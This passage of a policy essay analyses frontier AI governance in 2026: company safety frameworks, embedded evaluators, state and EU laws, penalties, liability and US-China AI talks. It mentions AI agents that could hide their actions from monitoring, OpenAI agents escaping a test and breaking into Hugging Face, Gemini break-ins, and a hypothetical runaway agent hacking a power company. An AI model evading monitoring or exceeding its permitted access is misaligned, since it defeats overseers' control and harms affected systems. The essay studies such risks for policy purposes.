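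In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues used public disclosures to score 16 companies' conduct against eight voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they didn't disclose, but outsiders couldn't distinguish them from companies that had none.

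Anthropic's February rewrite is hard to reconcile with the last of the Seoul promises, since the company can now go ahead without showing that catastrophic risk is contained. But the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that it has kept its word. A commitment is difficult to enforce, even through public criticism, when the signatory decides what counts as a breach.

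Anthropic has also published a review of its first year under its policy. It reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late, changed the tasks in another, left basic techniques out of some tests, and failed to design tests in one area to show the required safety margin. It judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. The lapses were small and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, but the company itself decided how serious they were and how to change the rule. The current policy adds a roughly annual third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were safe.

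### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and examines its training, safeguards and internal use of models, whereas most outside testers see only a model nearly ready for release. Amodei promised on 12 September to give such evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed later that month, also provides for outside auditors or evaluators.

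The outside evaluator METR got employee-level access at Anthropic in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms of Apollo's agreement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
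|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
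| Evaluator's reply | METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only what it needs for its assessment. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

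Among Anthropic's evaluators, METR has the strongest terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Money can also compromise evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic has a similar rule for reviewers of its risk reports, who must not have conflicts of interest.

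The arrangement has already given outsiders information they would not otherwise have. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace came from internal data and interviews. In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched all the flaws they found that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

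Better access doesn't solve every problem with testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may not reveal much about how a model behaves outside the tested settings. Evaluators also cannot stop a training run. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

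### Employees who report a breach

Employees may notice a broken promise before any evaluator does. Anthropic lets its staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

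These protections are in the same policy that the board can amend, and the company investigates most complaints itself. An employee who suspects the chief executive of breaking a promise may reasonably want to tell someone outside the company.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear could keep its new evaluators from learning what they need to know.

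California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators among these recipients. A developer could use its framework to fill this gap by allowing employees to discuss any safety concern with its embedded evaluators without asking permission, and by requiring someone other than management to review any dismissal that follows.

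## Turning voluntary commitments into legal duties

Until January 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. Legislators can turn the commitments in such a framework into legal duties in five steps: make the developer publish them, punish false statements about them, require reports of serious incidents, require an outside audit, and let a regulator stop a release. Each step addresses a weakness in the earlier ones. Publishing a commitment achieves little if the developer can lie about keeping it, and a ban on lying is hard to enforce without reports and audits that reveal the facts. An auditor who finds a serious danger can only document it unless somebody has the power to act on it.

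### How far each law goes

Three US states and the European Union have taken some of these steps. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws, which use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The table adds the EU's rules for models with systemic risk.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
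|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the Commission, with a public summary where needed |
| False statements | Punishable | Punishable | Punishable | Punishable if made to the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
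| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year | No audit, but the code usually requires outside evaluators |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

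California's SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to disobey its own framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But the developer writes the framework, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. The developer can also weaken the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law does not seem to have prevented this.

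The EU's AI Act is stronger on this point because it requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. A developer that fully follows a weak framework can therefore still break the law. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance another way.

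The value of a reporting duty depends on what counts as an incident. Under California's SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is injured or killed. The legislature had considered a broader definition but narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may have had to report the break-in on that ground, though lawyers could argue either side.

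Illinois is the only one of the four to require an annual audit. From 2028 the auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The audit checks compliance, so a developer that follows a weak framework should pass. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030, to give what the committee called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law left audits out.

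In September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires anyone to commission an audit. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from 2029 only registered auditors may check AI systems for compliance with state law. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered officials to open the register in 2027. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for auditors who can show expertise in AI risks. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Newsom also asked for expert advice by 16 November on stationing such auditors inside frontier developers, a "kill switch" the government could verify, and incident reports covering loss of control.

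Only the EU has a standing power to stop a release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a serious risk and take the model off the European market. Developers do not need its permission to launch, so it might not act until people are already using the model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new frontier models.

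Enforcement has hardly begun. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months, and there have been no widely reported fines under SB 53. Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported in California, because the reports are confidential. The state's first annual summary, which will leave out company names, is due in January 2027.

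### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. According to extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promised four layers of control:

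- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them

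These promises resemble what Illinois will require and go further in one respect, by adding a board committee. But the Accord is voluntary, sets no penalty and gives no official the power to bring a case. It also leaves open who the outside auditor should be and how the auditor should test the controls, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could hire a friendly auditor, agree on easy tests and still say it had kept its word. The board committee may not be very independent at Meta and xAI, where Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk decide who sits on the board.

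Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and California law may also give it slight legal force. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have an outside evaluator could face a penalty. A developer could also copy the four layers into its published framework, which would make breaking them a violation of SB 53. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

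### What a fine is worth

A fine deters a developer only if the expected penalty is more than the gain from the breach. The EU's maximum of 3% of yearly turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. For a company that earns $60 billion a year, which is between OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent rates, it comes to $1.8 billion. California's maximum of $1 million equals about nine minutes' revenue for the same company, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can impose for a later violation equals 26 minutes. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also set a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register, or about half a second's revenue.

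Suppose this company can get a month's lead over its rivals by skipping the last month of safety tests, and that the lead raises its sales that month by a fifth, from $5 billion to $6 billion. California would have to prove 1,000 separate violations to fine it the extra $1 billion. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the gain if the company were certain to pay it, but if the chance were only 50%, the expected fine would be $0.9 billion, less than the added revenue.

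The same comparison works for a company of any size, because the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue equals 36% of an average month's revenue. If a developer is certain to receive the maximum fine, it is deterred only when a month's lead is worth less than 36% of a month's revenue, and this threshold falls to 18% if the chance of the fine is 50%. The value of a lead is hard to estimate. Part of the extra revenue pays for compute, so the profit is smaller than the sales, but customers who switch may stay for years.

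A fine set as a percentage of revenue weighs most heavily on companies whose revenue comes mainly from other products. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, so it could face a fine of $12 billion over a single model. A developer with no sales yet would face at most €15 million, however much it had raised from investors.

Small fines can still matter. A lawsuit by a state attorney general can make internal documents public, and a finding that a listed company misled the public about its safety could lead shareholders to sue. These consequences probably worry directors more than the $1 million, but they are too hard to predict to be a good substitute for a penalty that exceeds the gain from breaking the law.

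Unlike a fine, barring a model from a market takes away the gain itself, so the Commission would not have to estimate what the company had gained. If a fifth of the company's sales come from the EU, its European revenue is $1 billion a month. A ban that stopped all of those sales would cost the company more than the maximum fine within two months, and the cost would keep growing until the company fixed the problem.

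A ban on one model would cost less than this if customers kept using the company's older ones. The model would also stay on sale in the rest of the world, where it could still harm Europeans, and the company could keep using it for its own research. Officials may also hesitate to use the power because European businesses would lose a tool they depend on while their competitors abroad kept it.

### Departing companies, dependent auditors and conflicting laws

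Companies sometimes warn that they will leave a place that regulates them. To escape Illinois's law, they would have to give up their customers there as well as move their offices, because it applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said on 1 December that inconsistent rules could make some services withdraw from states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was mainly worried about smaller businesses, which the frontier laws exempt from most duties. Latham & Watkins expect that developers' existing compliance programmes will meet most of Illinois's requirements with modest changes, so few would abandon a large state to avoid them.

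A developer's threat to withhold a product is more realistic where the duties are heavier. Meta kept a model from European customers in 2024, citing the unpredictability of EU regulation. If a developer withholds a model because it can't show that the model is safe, the law has worked as intended. Europeans lose out when a developer withholds a safe model because it finds the rules too slow or unclear. Clearer guidance would reduce that loss.

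Auditors may be reluctant to criticise the companies that pay them. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making payment depend on the results. California's rules also stop auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, or assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past year. These rules don't stop an auditor from being lenient in the hope of getting next year's contract. There are only a handful of large developers to audit, so losing one client could ruin a specialist firm. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors usually know little about AI safety and safety researchers have rarely done formal audits.

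A state could break this link by choosing the auditor itself. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and it could collect auditors' fees the same way. Assigning a different auditor every few years would also give each auditor less reason to please the company.

Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws conflict. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states use the same core template. The table supports the second view. The laws differ, but a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and has a yearly audit would satisfy the strictest version of both duties. Two laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. Schruers gave no example of this from frontier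 safety, only one from online child safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages and also restrict the personal information they would need to do it.

The conflicts could get worse as more states pass laws. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, although most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It estimates that a single national rule would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, almost all of it in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure is based on the group's own assumptions.

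### Federal pre-emption after the elections

Congress could end any conflict by passing a federal law that overrides state laws (pre-emption), but it has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

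The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a new federal law. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" laws off from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and no court has yet ruled on the commission's theory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

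Pressure can weaken or block state AI laws even without a court ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought over the original. In Utah, a bill similar to SB 53, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

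The elections of November 2026 changed what Congress is likely to pass. Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and they take over in January. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws, an approach called "floor pre-emption" because the federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

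Obernolte's support matters because Democrats can't pass the bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, which is 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than the Democrats have. New York's law and Illinois's registration duty will therefore almost certainly take effect in January, before Congress can settle the matter.

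A federal floor would also require someone to decide whether to compare state laws with it as a whole or duty by duty. Suppose Congress required yearly audits but gave developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's law would be stricter on incidents and weaker on audits. Comparing each duty would preserve New York's 72-hour deadline, but it would also keep the differences between states that companies want Congress to remove.

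### Liability and insurance

Liability makes developers pay for the harm their models cause, which gives them a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends strict liability for some kinds of AI harm, so that victims would not have to prove the developer was careless, and compulsory insurance for certain uses. An insurer can charge a careless developer more or insist on an inspection before offering cover. It also has more reason than an auditor to be strict, because it loses money if it overlooks a danger.

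Insurance works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. Insurers have seen almost no claims involving frontier models, and they cap what they pay on each policy. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed both that cap and everything the developer owns. To address this, the institute proposes expanding punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

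Suppose a careless practice has one chance in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer could pay only $200 billion of it. The other $800 billion would fall on the victims, so the developer avoids an expected cost of $800 million. If the same practice has one chance in ten of causing a minor accident, a court would have to add $8 billion in punitive damages for that accident to make the developer bear that expected cost. American courts are unlikely to award that much without new legislation, and perhaps not even then, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation.

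The EU is extending strict liability to software, including AI, through a directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive covers injuries, damage to personal property and loss of personal data, but not a business's losses when a model breaks into its systems. Victims must show that a defect in the product caused the harm, although courts can presume this in some complex cases.

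Regulation can help victims prove their case, because incident reports and audits create evidence they could use if a court ordered its release. Liability can also encourage audits. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, so a developer has some reason to commission one even though California doesn't require it. A developer that expects to be sued also has a reason to choose an auditor whose opinion a judge will respect.

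## Judging what governments have agreed so far

Even the strictest national law does not stop most developers abroad, so governments have also been negotiating with each other. Since 2023 they have mostly produced communiqués, joint statements that leaders or ministers issue after a meeting and that usually have no legal force. Readers can judge one by who signed it, what it forbids or requires, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

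In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that required them to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each sent inspectors to the other's bases, and either could withdraw, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating the treaty. No agreement on AI is this specific. Many use verbs such as "recognise" or "exchange views", and a government can keep a promise to exchange views by attending one meeting.

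### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

The table covers the main agreements among larger groups of countries. It has no column for penalties because none of these agreements sets any.

| Agreement | Who joined | What it asks of them | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Cooperate in identifying AI risks | Nobody |
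| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Work on thresholds for severe risks | Nobody |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Support open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Nobody |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Cooperate voluntarily on access to AI and its benefits | Nobody |
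| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch, but not China | Share research and run joint tests | Members compare their own results |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signatories include the US, the UK and the EU | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | A conference of member countries |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Open to all UN members | Discuss a yearly scientific report | Nobody |

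At Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China signed the same warning that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce their safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. In Seoul, ministers promised to work on thresholds for severe risks in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none, and no government faced consequences. Companies made more specific pledges in Seoul than governments did. By the New Delhi summit, the number of signatories had roughly tripled, but the main subject had moved from catastrophic risk to spreading AI's benefits.

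The institutes' network has no power over developers, but it does practical work. In their first joint exercise, the institutes tested one of Meta's open-weight models and found that small differences in method changed the results. Countries will need to settle such differences before they can rely on each other's tests. China is not in the network, so this will help less with Chinese developers.

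The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty in the table. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and requires them to report on how they carry it out. But it excludes national defence, lets countries exempt national security, and mostly leaves out research and development. Each country can also choose how to deal with private companies. A frontier developer could therefore train a dangerous model without its government breaching the treaty.

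The UN panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence without recommending policies, and neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. China prefers the UN. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether Beijing's new talks with Washington meant a change of position, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

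### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The US and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement included no checks. Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. But both published it, so either would find it awkward to deny.

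Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Washington they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments published separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts match almost line by line and differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump wants to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI", as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

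| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet again by November | "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November |
| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military decisions, November | Treasury secretary on television: humans must always be involved | Not in any written statement |
| Safeguards, November | Trump in interviews: some minimum limits would be good | Xi: coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

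Neither side defined "incident", which is a bigger problem than the name itself because either could later use a different word to justify a different scope. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

The AI dialogue between China and the United States is part of their trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry said that the first round took place within the eighth round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. Their direct access to their presidents helps, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt the work on safety. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

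### What was said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, three days after Washington announced its new chip rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. The first is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that "no major military operation" should start without a human. Ship defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second.

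VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version is in any written statement released after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi did say AI must always remain under human control, but he had also stated this general principle in Washington. The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because only one side has described it.

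TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide what "involved" means. An officer who has five seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved, but may not exercise much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits are clear. He said experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

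On AI safeguards more generally, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least some minimum limits. Asked what "minimum" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026) in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports that he also told Fox News the two governments would work together on reasonable rules. It also reports a plan to draft an "action plan" for carrying out what the leaders have agreed. The action plan could contain safeguards, but so far the two governments have not agreed on any minimum safeguard.

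Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, so there were no results from it as of early December. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

### What an incident channel can do

The channel was not yet working in mid-November. Senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly, according to Reuters' sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The next round of the dialogue was planned for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and its agenda was still under discussion earlier that month.

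Suppose an American developer's agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and break into a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack by the US government. With a working channel, Washington could tell them within hours, before they did something hard to reverse, that a company had lost control of a test. It could also list the affected systems, say when the agents would be shut down, and warn China about the flaw the agents had used so that others could repair it.

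This channel works only if companies promptly tell the US government what happened, but Google took months to disclose Gemini's break-ins. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules such as New York's 72-hour deadline.

Beijing would also have to believe the call. A government that had ordered the intrusion could use the channel to blame a runaway test, so the caller should be ready to share evidence such as the agents' logs. The call could also go unanswered, as when China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

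An incident channel doesn't directly slow anyone down. It doesn't change the profit from an early release, and it reports accidents, not the size of the model a rival is training. A developer that would hold back if it were sure its rival would do the same therefore learns little of what it needs to know. A series of alarming reports could have an indirect effect by persuading both governments that the technology is more dangerous than they thought. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger can make a joint stop possible.

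### Neither leader has offered to slow down

Before the September summit, Trump wrote of AI: "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." During that visit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while telling interviewers that some limits would be good. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

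The evidence for China's position is less direct, because it was Trump who said Beijing had refused. In his own remarks at the White House, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*, Xi called for human control of AI and for healthy competition, "a race of catching up with one another". He neither offered to slow down nor refused to discuss it, so an American negotiator who treated Trump's summary as settled would not find out whether China is willing to.

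Bessent set much the same limits on cooperation before the Shenzhen summit. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he said that American developers needed to keep their lead.

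Governments have been more willing to cooperate against outsiders. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China objected to such closed groupings.

### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of the dialogue think that officials who work together on easy problems will trust each other more on hard ones. Analysts cited by CBS News valued the September agreements because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) similarly argues that regular talks would reduce misjudgement and could lead to joint work on assessing risks. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, also told Ng that easy agreements build trust, but his example was farm trade, which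 he contrasted with AI and chips.

Sceptics expect the process to produce only symbolic steps. Unnamed analysts in DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* said competition over AI, chips and rare earths left little room for more. Small steps could do harm if leaders point to them when voters ask for rules. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development, said it "can't wait until 2027", and talks held every few months don't fit that timetable.

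The record so far partly supports each side. Bletchley was a modest step, and the institutes announced around it still employ people who test models. The Geneva talks of 2024 had much less lasting effect. The two governments returned to the subject in 2026 through the trade talks, led by different officials. Small steps seem to last when they create an organisation with staff and a continuing task, and the incident channel could still become one. For that, the two governments would need to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it, name officers who are always on duty and send regular test messages.

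None of that would require a developer to change how it builds or releases a model. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Running even a short list of required tests would take developers in both countries some time, and each government would want to know whether the other was enforcing them.

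## Designing an agreement that limits AI development

A treaty that stopped developers from going past a certain point would require each country to give up far more than a shared list of tests would, so its drafters would have to settle in advance what happens when someone cheats or leaves. Researchers have written the most detailed drafts. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles that would halt frontier development, potentially for decades.

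Other proposals are less demanding. Belfield proposes four institutions: national rules for large training runs, an international AI agency to check those rules, a Secure Chips Agreement that denies advanced chips to countries that fail the check, and a joint AI project run by the United States and its allies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers of large models would face audits from the start, but AI safety institutes would order a pause only if they found the risks unacceptable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme that needs no treaty, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that might lead to dominance. It is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

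| | Belfield's institutions | MIRI's draft treaty | Conditional treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Chip exports to countries without approved regulation | Training runs, chip clusters and AI research | Large models that fail audits | A rival's bid for dominance |
| Who judges | An international agency | A council of the US and China | A network of safety institutes | Each state for itself |
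| What follows a breach | Loss of chip supplies | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | An order to pause | Sabotage, then force |

### What to limit

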